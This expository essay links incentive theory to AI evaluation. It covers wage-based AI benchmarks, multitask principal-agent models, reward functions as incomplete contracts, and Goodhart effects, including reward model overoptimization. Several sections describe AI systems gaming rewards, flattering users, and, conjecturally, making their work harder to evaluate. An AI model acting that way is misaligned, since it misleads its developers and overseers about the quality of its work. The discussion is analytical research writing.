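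Like Miller, Mulligan thinks that people deserve income on the basis of their contribution. He finds conceptual problems in the main alternatives, effort and the costs a person has borne. But he concludes that contribution alone is not enough, because people can make a real contribution and still collect rent for it that they do not deserve. Paying rent does not bring any extra work or resources into use, so in principle a government could tax it away without losing any output. In practice, nobody can tell exactly how much of Kershaw's salary is rent.

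Olsaretti (2009), in *Productive contributions and deserved market rewards*, examines Miller's account of deserved market rewards and doubts that free-market rewards adequately reflect contributions. Her main reservation, however, is about the claim that a distribution according to contribution would be just. Miller replies to the objection about luck by arguing that a lucky opportunity does not cancel the credit for what a person does with it. This is persuasive for a medal, which is meant to honour one performance, but less so for incomes, which also determine how well people can live.

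### AI benchmarks that use labour prices

In 2025, AI researchers began using the same wages and fees to measure how much economically valuable work AI could do. The three best-known benchmarks do this in different ways.

In *GDPval*, an OpenAI project, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) used GDP and wage data mainly to choose the tasks. They took the nine sectors that each account for more than 5 per cent of American GDP. Within each sector they picked the occupations with the largest total wages, keeping only those where at least 60 per cent of the work, weighted by importance and frequency, was digital. A language model classified each of an occupation's tasks as digital or not. The resulting 44 occupations together earn $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, 30 for each occupation. Each task takes an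 expert about seven hours on average.

Each task has a dollar value, which is its estimated completion time multiplied by the median hourly wage in the occupation. At $50 an hour, a seven-hour task is valued at $350. This value measures labour cost, so a slower way of doing the task raises it. Two legal memos that each take seven hours have the same value, even if one saves a company and nobody reads the other.

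The main GDPval score does not use these dollar values. Experts in the occupation compare a model's work with a professional's, without being told which is which, and the score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. The 220 tasks used for scoring include five from each occupation, so every occupation counts equally, whatever its wage bill. Two experts judging the same pair agreed only 71 per cent of the time.

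SWE-Lancer, a benchmark OpenAI published in early 2025, scores models by the prices of the jobs they complete. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), it contains more than 1,400 software jobs from the freelance site Upwork, worth over $1 million in actual payments, with some worth up to $32,000 each. In most of the programming jobs, a model has to write code that passes tests which experienced engineers have checked three times. In the management jobs, it has to choose the same proposal as the original manager from a set of competing ones. A model that chooses correctly gets credit for the job's full price, although somebody else would still have to write the code, so one contributor gets the whole reward for joint production.

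The *Remote Labor Index* (RLI) contains whole projects, such as an animated advertisement or a set of architectural drawings. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought samples of past work and the original instructions from freelancers, and recorded what each project had cost. They rejected more than half and kept 240 projects worth $143,991. The median project cost $200 and the mean was $633, so a few expensive projects make up much of the total. Three people compare each AI submission with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects that pass, and a second score adds up their prices.

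The two scores can rank AI systems differently. These were the results for four of the systems tested at the launch in October 2025:

| System | Projects passed | Price of those projects | Share of total price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | $1,720 | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | $1,280 | 0.9% |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | $1,180 | 0.8% |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | $858 | 0.6% |

Grok 4 passed more projects than GPT-5 but earned less, because it passed cheaper ones. All four did better by number than by price.

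#### Scores in 2026

When GDPval launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professionals in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. Arora's *GDPVAL* (2025) reports 70.9 per cent for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and OpenAI announced 83 per cent for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. OpenAI has since moved to GDPval v2, which has longer assignments. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it in November than the previous Astra model, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

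Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the early leader on SWE-Lancer, passed 26.2 per cent of the programming jobs and 44.9 per cent of the management jobs, earning about $403,000 of the $1 million available. By February 2026, OpenAI was reporting 81.4 per cent for GPT-5.3-Codex on the public set of programming jobs.

RLI scores stayed low for longer and then rose quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (July 2026) gives 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5, 8.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, from November, gives 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, 21.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

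Judging the work is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tested an AI agent as a judge. The team set the agent's pass mark to match human judges on older models, which passed about 3.3 per cent of projects. On the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, the agent passed 17.9 and 18.8 per cent of projects, between two and three times as many as the human judges did. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. One of GPT-5.5's submissions included an attractive picture of a bathroom made by an image generator, but the 3D model it was meant to show was crude. A judge who does not open the 3D file would miss this. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, also uses AI judges for its own version of GDPval. systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* describes a June 2026 change from one AI judge to a panel of three, with human experts' work set at about 1,000 on a chess-style rating scale.

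#### What the prices leave out

Choosing tasks by GDP and wages excludes all unpaid work. GDPval calculates a task's value by multiplying hours by a wage, which is essentially how American statisticians value housework. The same formula could cover unpaid childcare, but GDPval's rule for choosing occupations excludes it.

All three benchmarks also leave out much paid work. GDPval omits manual labour and tasks that depend on unwritten know-how, confidential personal data, specialist in-house software or talking to people. RLI omits physical jobs, tutoring and other work with clients, team projects, and anything whose results take months to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. SWE-Lancer covers only software. The benchmarks are limited to work that researchers can package and grade, which excludes much of care, teaching and management, where spillovers and joint production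 are large.

GDPval also gives the model a complete description of the task, but working out what needs doing is often part of a job. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave models less context, performance fell. The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects, where a model has to gather the context itself. In October, the two leading models met 65 per cent of the marking criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November, none of six newer or comparable models reached the standard Epoch expects of an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

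Prices are not a good guide to difficulty for AI either. On RLI, the Center for AI Safety did not find that AI failed more often on projects that took a person longer and therefore cost more. Models finish some digital art and coding projects in minutes that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing a piece of music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

The prices themselves change once AI can do the work. RLI fixes each project's value at what the freelancer charged. Mazeika and colleagues track the effect of cheaper AI separately, with a figure they call autoflation:

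$$\text{autoflation} = 1 - \frac{\sum \min\left(\text{human cost},\ \text{cheapest successful AI cost}\right)}{\sum \text{human cost}}$$

Suppose three projects are priced at $200, $600 and $1,200, and AI completes only the $200 one, for $10. The automation rate is 33 per cent, the AI has earned $200 of $2,000, or 10 per cent, and autoflation, the fall in the total cost of the projects, is 9.5 per cent. The saving is not always so large, since the Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project, and half of the RLI projects cost $200 or less when a person did them.

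If the $200 project was a logo and every client could get an equally good one for $10, competition would push the price of such logos towards $10. By the marginal productivity argument, a designer who still made them by hand would then contribute $10 with each one, even though the client would receive the same logo as before.

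## Effort that the measure leaves out

Income leaves out unpaid childcare, and benchmarks built on wages leave out most teaching and care. When pay or training depends on such a measure, effort on unmeasured work goes unrewarded. Effort then shifts towards measured work and away from other work that is at least as valuable, which economists call distortion.

Noise, or random error in a measure, is a separate problem. A ten-question test on the whole curriculum is a noisy measure of what a class has learned, since some classes do well only because the right questions came up. But a teacher who teaches the whole curriculum better will still get higher scores on average, so a bonus based on the test encourages the right work. A long, carefully marked spelling test is far more precise, but a bonus based on it encourages teachers to drop everything except spelling.

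### What noise costs

In the standard economic model of incentives, which Gibbons (2001) reviews in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, a worker's output is effort plus luck, and pay is a salary plus a bonus rate *b* for each unit of output. The best rate is:

$$b^* = \frac{1}{1 + r\sigma^2 c''}$$

Here *r* is how much the worker dislikes risk, σ² is the variance of the luck, and *c*″ is how quickly extra effort becomes harder for the worker. If *r* and *c*″ are both 1, the best rate is 1 with no luck, a half when the variance is 1, and a fifth when it is 4. Luck lowers the best rate because a worker who dislikes risk has to be compensated for pay that depends on it. Even at a fifth, the bonus still encourages useful work, but less of it.

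Zuo (2024), in *Learning Under Moral Hazard with Instrumental Regression and Generalized Method of Moments*, studies a worker with several tasks and a noisy signal for each that is right on average. If doubling all effort quadruples its cost, the employer earns most by paying exactly half of each task's true value. Two tasks worth £3 and £4 a unit would carry bonuses of £1.50 and £2. The employer keeps half because the model has no fixed salary to adjust. The bonuses are in the same ratio as the values, so the worker divides effort between the tasks as the employer would want. However, this result needs a signal for every task, and it assumes a worker who does not mind risk. (Noise also causes trouble when an employer picks out only the top scorer, who has probably been lucky.)

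### A bonus for one task out of two

*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) extends a 1992 model and treats distortion and risk as separate properties of a performance measure. Gibbons gives a simple version with two tasks. For example, a technician might repair machines and advise customers. Each unit of effort is worth £3 to the firm if it goes into repairs and £4 if it goes into advice. The cost to the technician is half the sum of the squares of the effort on each task. The firm can count repairs but has no record of advice.

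If the firm could observe everything, it would want 3 units of effort on repairs and 4 on advice. The work would be worth £25 and would cost the technician £12.50, which leaves a surplus of £12.50 for the firm and the technician to share.

With a bonus of *b* pounds per unit of repairs, the technician does *b* units, because at that point one more would cost as much as it pays, and puts no effort into advice. The surplus is therefore 3*b* − *b*²/2, which is highest, at £4.50, when the bonus is £3. Above £3, the extra repairs cost the technician more than they are worth to the firm. At £6 the surplus is zero, and any higher bonus makes it negative. At £8, for example, the technician does repairs worth £24 at a cost of £32, and accepts this because the bonus pays £64.

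The £4.50 is 36 per cent of the possible £12.50. The percentage depends only on the angle θ between two arrows. One arrow, *f* = (3, 4), gives the value of each task, and the other, *g* = (1, 0), gives the effect of each task on the measure:

$$\frac{\text{best surplus with the measure}}{\text{best possible surplus}} = \cos^2\theta = \frac{(f_1g_1+f_2g_2)^2}{(f_1^2+f_2^2)(g_1^2+g_2^2)}$$

Here the cosine is 3/5, and its square is 0.36. Counting repairs in tenths of a unit would change the best bonus to 30p but leave the surplus at £4.50, because the arrow would get longer without changing direction. If the measure instead included both tasks but with the weights swapped, 4 for repairs and 3 for advice, the best surplus would be £11.52, or 92 per cent of the maximum. In this example, including advice in the measure matters much more than giving it the right weight.

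To compare noise with distortion in the same example, suppose the firm could measure the total value of the technician's work, but with a random error whose standard deviation is £5. A technician with a risk aversion of 1 would need compensation for the uncertain pay, and the best bonus would be half of measured value. The surplus would be £6.25, still more than the £4.50 from the exact count of repairs. The variance of the error would have to rise from 25 to about 44 before the exact count became the better measure.

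Correlation with the target is therefore a poor test of a performance measure. Gibbons, explaining Baker's argument, compares a company's accounting earnings with its share price. Both rise in a boom and fall in a recession, so they may be closely correlated. But earnings reflect only short-term work, and a manager whose pay depends on them has a reason to neglect long-term work that would raise the share price. A reward model that agrees with human raters on a set of existing answers raises the same concern, because that agreement doesn't show which changes its scores will encourage in new answers.

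### When the tasks compete

The technician in Gibbons's version puts no effort into advice even without a bonus, so a bonus cannot reduce that effort. Gibbons points out that this cost function excludes a potentially important case, where more effort on one task makes the other harder. That case is central to Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). Their leading example is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to teach the basic skills that the tests covered.

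Holmstrom and Milgrom also drop the assumption that people work only for a bonus. Their workers take some pleasure in the job and do a certain amount of everything for a fixed wage, so a bonus on measured work can draw effort away from the rest. If the employer can't measure the second task at all, the best bonus on the first is:

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,\dfrac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}}{1 + r\sigma^2\left(C_{11} - \dfrac{C_{12}^2}{C_{22}}\right)}$$

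*B*<sub>1</sub> and *B*<sub>2</sub> are the values of one more unit of effort on each task. *C*<sub>11</sub> and *C*<sub>22</sub> are how quickly the cost of another unit of each task rises as the worker does more of it, and *C*<sub>12</sub> is how much a unit of one task adds to the cost of the next unit of the other. The denominator adjusts for noise. The numerator is the value of more work on the measured task minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces.

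For a technician who does not mind risk, with the earlier values of £3 and £4, the formula gives a bonus of 3 − 4*c*, where *c* stands for *C*<sub>12</sub>. If repairs and advice do not compete, *c* is 0 and the best bonus is £3, as before. At *c* = 0.5 it is £1, and at 0.75 the firm should pay no bonus. Above 0.75 the bonus is negative, a charge on each repair. If advice makes repairs easier, perhaps because well-advised customers look after their machines, *c* is negative. At −0.5 the best bonus is £5, more than a unit of repairs is worth, because paying for repairs also produces advice.

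The table shows the case of *c* = 0.5 for a technician who enjoys the work enough to do 2 units of each task without a bonus. The cost of effort is ½*t*<sub>1</sub>² + ½*t*<sub>2</sub>² + ½*t*<sub>1</sub>*t*<sub>2</sub> − 3(*t*<sub>1</sub> + *t*<sub>2</sub>), where *t*<sub>1</sub> is effort on repairs, *t*<sub>2</sub> is effort on advice, and the last term represents enjoyment of the work.

| Bonus per unit of repairs | Effort on repairs | Effort on advice | Surplus |
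|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | £20.00 |
| £1 | 3.3 | 1.3 | £20.67 |
| £3 | 6 | 0 | £18.00 |

The £3 bonus was the best choice when the tasks did not compete, but it now leaves the two sides worse off than no bonus. Even the best bonus adds only 67p.

Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a case where the best contract has no bonus. A homeowner hires a builder and cares about both speed and careful work, but can measure only speed. Suppose the builder will work eight hours a day for a fixed wage and does not mind how the hours are divided. The value of a day's work is the hours spent on care multiplied by the hours spent on speed. If the builder spends four hours on each, as the homeowner asks, the value is 16. A small bonus for finishing early would give the builder a reason to move every hour to speed, which would reduce the value to zero.

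Holmstrom and Milgrom use the problem of unmeasured effort to explain why home-renovation contracts rarely reward finishing on time, although delays are common and very disruptive. Commercial construction contracts often do reward it, and commercial buyers are better able to specify and check quality. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge another plausible explanation, that homeowners often change the design halfway through, which would make a deadline clause useless.

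The result depends on three assumptions. First, the builder does some good work for a fixed wage, since otherwise the wage would buy nothing. Second, hours are perfectly interchangeable between the tasks. If they are not, a small bonus can be better than none, as in the table. Third, the job is worthless without careful work. If careful work only adds to the value, a strong bonus for speed may be worth its cost. Gibbons mentions a company that installs car windscreens, where switching from salaries to piece rates raised output, partly because people worked harder and partly because the new system attracted workers who did well under it. Windscreen installation is narrow and easy to monitor, so a piece rate leaves out little.

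Employers can also protect unmeasured work without paying for it. One way is to limit activities that compete with it, such as things staff do for themselves during working hours. Another is to split the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer with two identical workers should give the easily measured tasks to one, with strong incentives, and the rest to the other. A school might then pay a bonus to a teacher of basic skills and a plain salary to a separate teacher of writing and reasoning.

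Ownership can have a similar effect. When Holmstrom and Milgrom wrote, McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 per cent of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid royalties of at most 10 per cent of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus on sales or profit. A franchisee also owns the restaurant's long-term value, which is a reason not to ruin it for a quick sale. A salaried manager has no such stake, so a strong sales bonus would be riskier. This pattern fits the theory but does not rule out other explanations. Studies of electronics companies provide somewhat better evidence. The best predictor of whether a company used its own sales staff instead of independent agents was how hard it was to measure each salesperson's results, and most of the rival explanations researchers tested had no significant effect.

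Firms can also protect unmeasured work through hiring. In *Misaligned Agents*, Chaigneau (2026) uses a model to show that firms do best to hire managers who already favour the goals that are hard to measure. The firm can then offer strong bonuses for measured goals and rely on the manager's own preferences to prevent neglect of the others. This could explain why some companies with environmental and social commitments tie little of the chief executive's pay to them but choose a chief executive who cares about them. The mismatch between pay and goals would then be deliberate and sensible, though Kerr might have counted it as rewarding A while hoping for B.

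### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

AI developers have the same difficulty writing down everything they want. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function, the rule that assigns a reward to each thing an AI system might do, with a legal contract. A complete contract would specify what the agent gets for every action in every circumstance, but real contracts never come close. For example, a contract to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday does not cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

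Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that most reasons for gaps in contracts also apply to reward functions. People can't foresee every circumstance, and covering more of them takes time and money. Courts can't enforce terms that nobody can verify, and developers can't train on a goal that nobody knows how to turn into a reward signal. Sometimes a gap is deliberate. Two companies may leave a price open because they expect to know more next year, and a developer may release a system with a provisional reward and plan to revise it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that errors in the reward function are routine and largely unavoidable, so developers should design for them instead of treating each one as an accident.

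The comparison with employment is imperfect. Employees have interests of their own that the contract must work around, whereas an AI system gets its goals from its designer, so in principle the two need not conflict. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a conflict can still arise once training on an imperfect reward begins, because behaviour that scores well may then leave the designer worse off.

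Human contracts also rely on courts and shared understanding to fill their gaps. If a supplier delivers rotten peas, a court will probably find an implied term about quality, and most suppliers already know that rotten peas are unacceptable. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield see the main research task as building AI that can fill gaps with this kind of shared understanding. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the unmeasured work also depends on something other than the reward, namely the builder's willingness to work carefully for a fixed wage.

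### How much an incomplete proxy can cost

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens if a system optimises an incomplete proxy indefinitely. In the model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but the proxy covers only some of them. Limited resources force trade-offs among the attributes, and the system keeps changing the world to raise the proxy.

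"Consequences of Misaligned AI" uses the example of a website's recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, a limit that represents users' attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality is harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The system's designers therefore use revenue plus engagement quality as their proxy.

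Suppose the site begins with revenue and engagement quality at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7. This uses the whole allowance, since 1 + 1 + 49 + 49 = 100. If the system then raises revenue and engagement quality together and lowers diversity and well-being together, it goes through these stages:

| Revenue and engagement quality | Diversity and well-being | Proxy | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
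| 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| 7 each | 1 each | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 each | 0 each | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Utility rises at first because revenue starts so low. One more unit of the allowance put into revenue initially raises utility by about 0.5, while taking a unit from well-being lowers it by only about 0.07. The gain and loss are equal when all four attributes are at 5. After that, each step lowers utility, but the system continues because the proxy still rises. The last rise in the proxy, from 14 to 14.14, reduces utility by nearly 2. A different route would have different middle stages but finish at the same point.

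Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under two conditions, optimising any incomplete proxy for long enough takes utility below any given level. First, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. They also prove a converse. If the possible states with utility at or above some level extend without limit, there is a proxy that the system can optimise while utility keeps returning to that level or higher.

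The recommendation example does not show losses of this size. The theorem requires that lowering an attribute always frees resources, but the example squares each score, so lowering one frees resources only until it reaches zero. A well-being score of −3 uses as much of the allowance as a score of 3. The proxy is highest when both omitted attributes are zero, so total utility stops falling at 14.14. If a site started with diversity at 10 and everything else at zero, its total would rise from 10 to 14.14.

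Changing the resource limit produces the unlimited loss. Suppose the site trades only revenue against well-being, the square of revenue plus well-being cannot exceed 100, and well-being can go below zero. At a revenue of 10, well-being is 0 and the total is 10. At a revenue of 20, well-being is −300 and the total is −280. At a revenue of 50, the total is −2,350. Each extra unit of revenue requires a larger sacrifice of well-being than the last.

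How far this applies to a real system depends on whether the omitted attributes can keep falling without reducing the proxy. Users may eventually leave a harmful website, which would reduce its revenue too. The theorem also describes where optimisation ends, so a developer who stops early may see only gains. In the table, total utility improves until the proxy has gone from 2 to 10. Penalising movement away from the reference policy is one way to stop early, but it does not determine the best stopping point.

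Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a system that must hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any rise in a suitably designed proxy is a real improvement. In the recommendation example, however, this rule would prevent any improvement. With diversity and well-being fixed at 7, revenue and engagement quality have only 2 units of the allowance to share, and 1 each is already the best split. The designers can make more progress if they keep changing which attributes the proxy covers.

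### An index of distortion

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory to AI systems. It assumes that the quality of an answer has many dimensions, evaluation covers only some of them, training affects behaviour, and the system has limited effort to divide among the dimensions. The system gives each dimension a weight that mixes what the evaluation rewards with what the developer values. A parameter, λ, sets the mix, from 0 for a system that has fully adopted the developer's values to 1 for a system that responds only to the evaluation.

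They then define a distortion index for each dimension, the system's weight divided by the developer's:

$$D_i = \begin{cases} \lambda\,\dfrac{r_i}{w_i} + (1-\lambda) & \text{if the evaluation covers dimension } i \\[2ex] 1-\lambda & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

Here *w<sub>i</sub>* is the value the developer puts on the dimension and *r<sub>i</sub>* is its weight in the evaluation. Developers can often estimate *r<sub>i</sub>* before release by calculating how a reward model's score responds to small changes in an answer. An employer usually cannot examine a manager's judgements in this way. Wang and Huang use the index to explain flattery. If raters have trouble telling an uncomfortable truth from a pleasing mistake, the reward model gives too much weight to users' satisfaction, and the trained system puts too much effort into pleasing them.

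Their main result is that dimensions outside the evaluation get less effort than they should. The table gives an example with three equally valuable dimensions: a pleasant tone, accuracy and checking sources. The evaluation does not cover checking sources. It gives accuracy a weight of 0.5 in both the "strong" and "weak" cases, and gives tone a weight of 2 in the strong case and 0.6 in the weak one. In both cases, λ is 0.5, quality in each dimension is the square root of the effort spent on it, and the ideal is to spend a third of the effort on each dimension.

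| Dimension | Index, strong reward for tone | Share of effort | Index, weak reward for tone | Share of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant tone | 1.5 | 73% | 0.8 | 44% |
| Accuracy | 0.75 | 18% | 0.75 | 39% |
| Checking sources | 0.5 | 8% | 0.5 | 17% |

Checking sources gets much less than a third in both cases, as Wang and Huang predict. But the example contradicts their claim that a dimension covered by the evaluation gets too little effort whenever its index is below 1. Accuracy has an index of 0.75 in both cases, but it gets too little effort in one and too much in the other. When total effort is fixed, the result depends on how a dimension's index compares with the others. Their claim that a higher index always means more effort also fails if the developer values the dimensions unequally, since a dimension with four times the value can get more effort than the others despite a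 low index.

A single overall score can be a good guide if it responds to every dimension in the right proportion. If the score equalled the developer's true valuation of the whole answer, a system that maximised it would divide its effort correctly. The firm's noisy measure of the technician's total value was also a single number, and it was better than an exact count of repairs. Real reward models do not respond to every dimension in the right proportion, so distortion remains likely in practice, but it comes from their errors and not from compressing the dimensions into one number.

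Wang and Huang also argue that distortion gets worse as AI systems use more tools. Each tool adds a dimension of quality, and so does each pair of tools that work together, since the system has to pass results correctly from one to the other. With ten tools that all interact, there are at least 10 + 45 = 55 dimensions, and with a hundred there are at least 5,050. If the developer can afford five checks per tool, the checks cover 50 of the 55 dimensions but only 500 of the 5,050. Unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of the number of tools, the share of dimensions checked approaches zero.

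The speed of this decline depends on how many pairs of tools interact. If only one pair in ten interacts, the hundred-tool system has about 595 dimensions and the same checks cover 84 per cent of them. The argument also counts every dimension equally, although a developer would check the most important ones first. One test of the final result, such as whether a program runs correctly, can also detect failures in many pairs of tools without listing the pairs. Wang and Huang suggest giving the same model more tools and measuring whether the unevaluated parts of its work get worse, but they do not run the experiment.

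They accept that the distortion is smaller when effort on one dimension also helps another. Careful reasoning, for example, improves both accuracy and coherence, much as advice can make repairs easier. They also conjecture, with an incomplete proof, that a sufficiently capable system would spend some of its effort on making its work harder to evaluate, which could make a more capable system less useful to its developer.

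### Evidence from nursing homes and factories

The Nursing Home Quality Initiative, a mandatory American programme, began publishing nursing homes' scores for some aspects of care but not others. Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, compared quality before and after the programme and found that scores improved on the published aspects and got worse on the unpublished ones. Families also gave more weight to the published scores when choosing a home, so homes had a commercial reason to raise them even though nobody paid them a bonus.

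Lu found no evidence that the homes cut the resources they devoted to quality. This makes cost-cutting a less likely reason for the decline in unpublished care and supports the explanation that staff moved their attention. A comparison over time is still weaker evidence than an experiment, because other changes in the same years could have affected some aspects of care more than others. In testimony to a US Senate committee, Lu (2023) described the neglect of unpublished care as "teaching to the test" and noted that medical providers may also choose patients who will improve their scores. Some of the measured improvement could therefore reflect healthier patients instead of better care.

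In *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure*, Lu found that non-profit homes responded as much as for-profit homes did, with quality rising on disclosed aspects and falling on less disclosed ones, even though many non-profit homes exist to serve a religious or charitable purpose. This is a reason for caution about any plan that relies on good motives to protect unmeasured work, including Chaigneau's proposal about hiring. It does not test that proposal directly, because a home's legal status is only a rough guide to what its managers care about.

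A measure can also leave out periods of time. The working paper *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* studies a central inspection of nursing homes. The homes responded strongly in several core areas of care, but nearly all of the responses dropped away as soon as the inspection ended. The ratings therefore probably don't show how good a home is on an ordinary day. They still predicted which homes were better, so they could help a family choose between two homes.

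*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2018) reports a field experiment in China in which factory workers received a bonus based on the quantity they produced. Managers could see only quantity, so the researchers hired inspectors to check quality without the workers' knowledge. This design is close to ideal because workers had no reason to protect a quality score they did not know existed. According to the 2013 version of the study, the data included more than 2,200 observations of 126 workers, or about 17 per worker.

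The effect of the bonus depended on how the factory already paid its workers. In 2013, Hong and colleagues reported a large rise in quantity and a sharp fall in quality among workers on a flat base wage. Among those already on piece rates, quantity rose only a little and quality did not change. In the version published in 2018, Hong and colleagues reported more cautiously that workers in general gave up quality for quantity, but that the effect was statistically significant only for those on the flat wage.

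The difference between the two groups fits the theory. For a worker on a flat wage, the bonus is the first reward for speed, while a worker on piece rates already has one and gets only a little more. But the small effect on the piece-rate group does not show that piece rates do not harm quality. Those workers may have given up some quality for speed before the experiment began, which would have left less for the bonus to reduce.

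## Strong selection on an imperfect score

Random error makes a bonus weaker and more expensive, but the bonus still encourages the right work. The same error does more harm when an employer or a developer uses the measure to pick one winner from a large field, because the highest score usually comes partly from high quality and partly from lucky error.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and the employer hires the one with the highest test score. Each score is the applicant's true quality plus an independent random error. Quality and error each follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The same arithmetic applies to best-of-*n* sampling, in which a language model writes *n* answers to a question and a reward model picks the one it scores highest.

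If quality and error are independent and each has a variance of 1, the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score averages about 4.6 (3.24 × 1.41). Quality and error vary equally, so each accounts for half of that on average. An employer who takes the score at face value expects someone 4.6 standard deviations of quality above the average applicant and gets someone about 2.3 above. The best of the 1,000 applicants is about 3.2 above average but usually doesn't have the highest score.

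For any two variances, the expected quality behind a score *s* is:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality} \mid s] = \mu + (s-\mu)\,\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_E^2}$$

Here μ is the average quality, σ<sub>Q</sub>² is the variance of quality, σ<sub>E</sub>² is the variance of the error, and the error averages zero. If the variance of the error is three times that of quality, the fraction is a quarter, the winning score rises to about 6.5, and the winner's expected quality drops to 1.6.

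*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of artificial agents, treats this as the easiest kind of Goodhart problem to beat because Bayes' theorem can be used to correct for it. The correction makes the employer's forecast more accurate, but it changes the order of the applicants only if some scores are noisier than others. If it halves every applicant's distance from the average, for example, the order stays the same and the same person gets the job.

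### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant use "Goodhart effect" for any case where optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a proxy and its target. They distinguish four kinds, which often occur together. The employer's disappointment is an example of regressional Goodhart, where selecting for the proxy also selects for its error.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches cases unlike those in which people first observed the relationship between a proxy and its target. For example, a wind gauge that reads too low above its design limit predicts damage well on ordinary days but poorly in a hurricane.

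In causal Goodhart, an intervention changes the relationship between the proxy and the goal. Pupils' scores on two tests may be correlated partly because some pupils are better at taking tests. If a teacher trains the whole class in test-taking, that difference shrinks, and a high score on one test becomes weaker evidence of a high score on the other.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with goals of its own, such as someone who deliberately manipulates the measure.

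Regressional Goodhart alone never makes quality fall if quality and error are both normal. The fraction in the formula is always above zero, so every rise in the winning score brings some rise in expected quality. With equal variances, a larger field gives these results:

| Applicants | Winner's score | Winner's quality | Quality of the best applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
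| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

As the number of applicants grows, the employer's disappointment rises from 1.1 to 2.7, but the quality of the person hired also rises. If an experiment shows quality falling as selection gets stronger, some other kind of error must be involved.

### The rise and fall of the gold score

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) made the first careful measurement of such a fall. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced people with a fixed "gold" reward model and treated its score as the truth. This model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. Gao and colleagues used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller reward models as proxies, with between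 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised language models against a proxy, using either best-of-*n* sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy score went on rising. Gao and colleagues fitted one curve for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

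*R* is the gain in gold score over the starting policy, and *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from it. The values of α and β differ between the methods. Roughly, α measures how much optimisation helps at first, and β how quickly the benefit wears off.

With best-of-*n* sampling, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so picking the best of 1,000 answers gives 5.9 nats. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gain would peak at 1.25 when the divergence reached 6.25 nats and return to zero at 25 nats. On the best-of-*n* curve, the gain always returns to zero at four times the divergence at which it peaks, and on the reinforcement learning curve at about 7.4 times. Beyond that point, if the curves hold that far, the optimised policy is worse than the one it started from.

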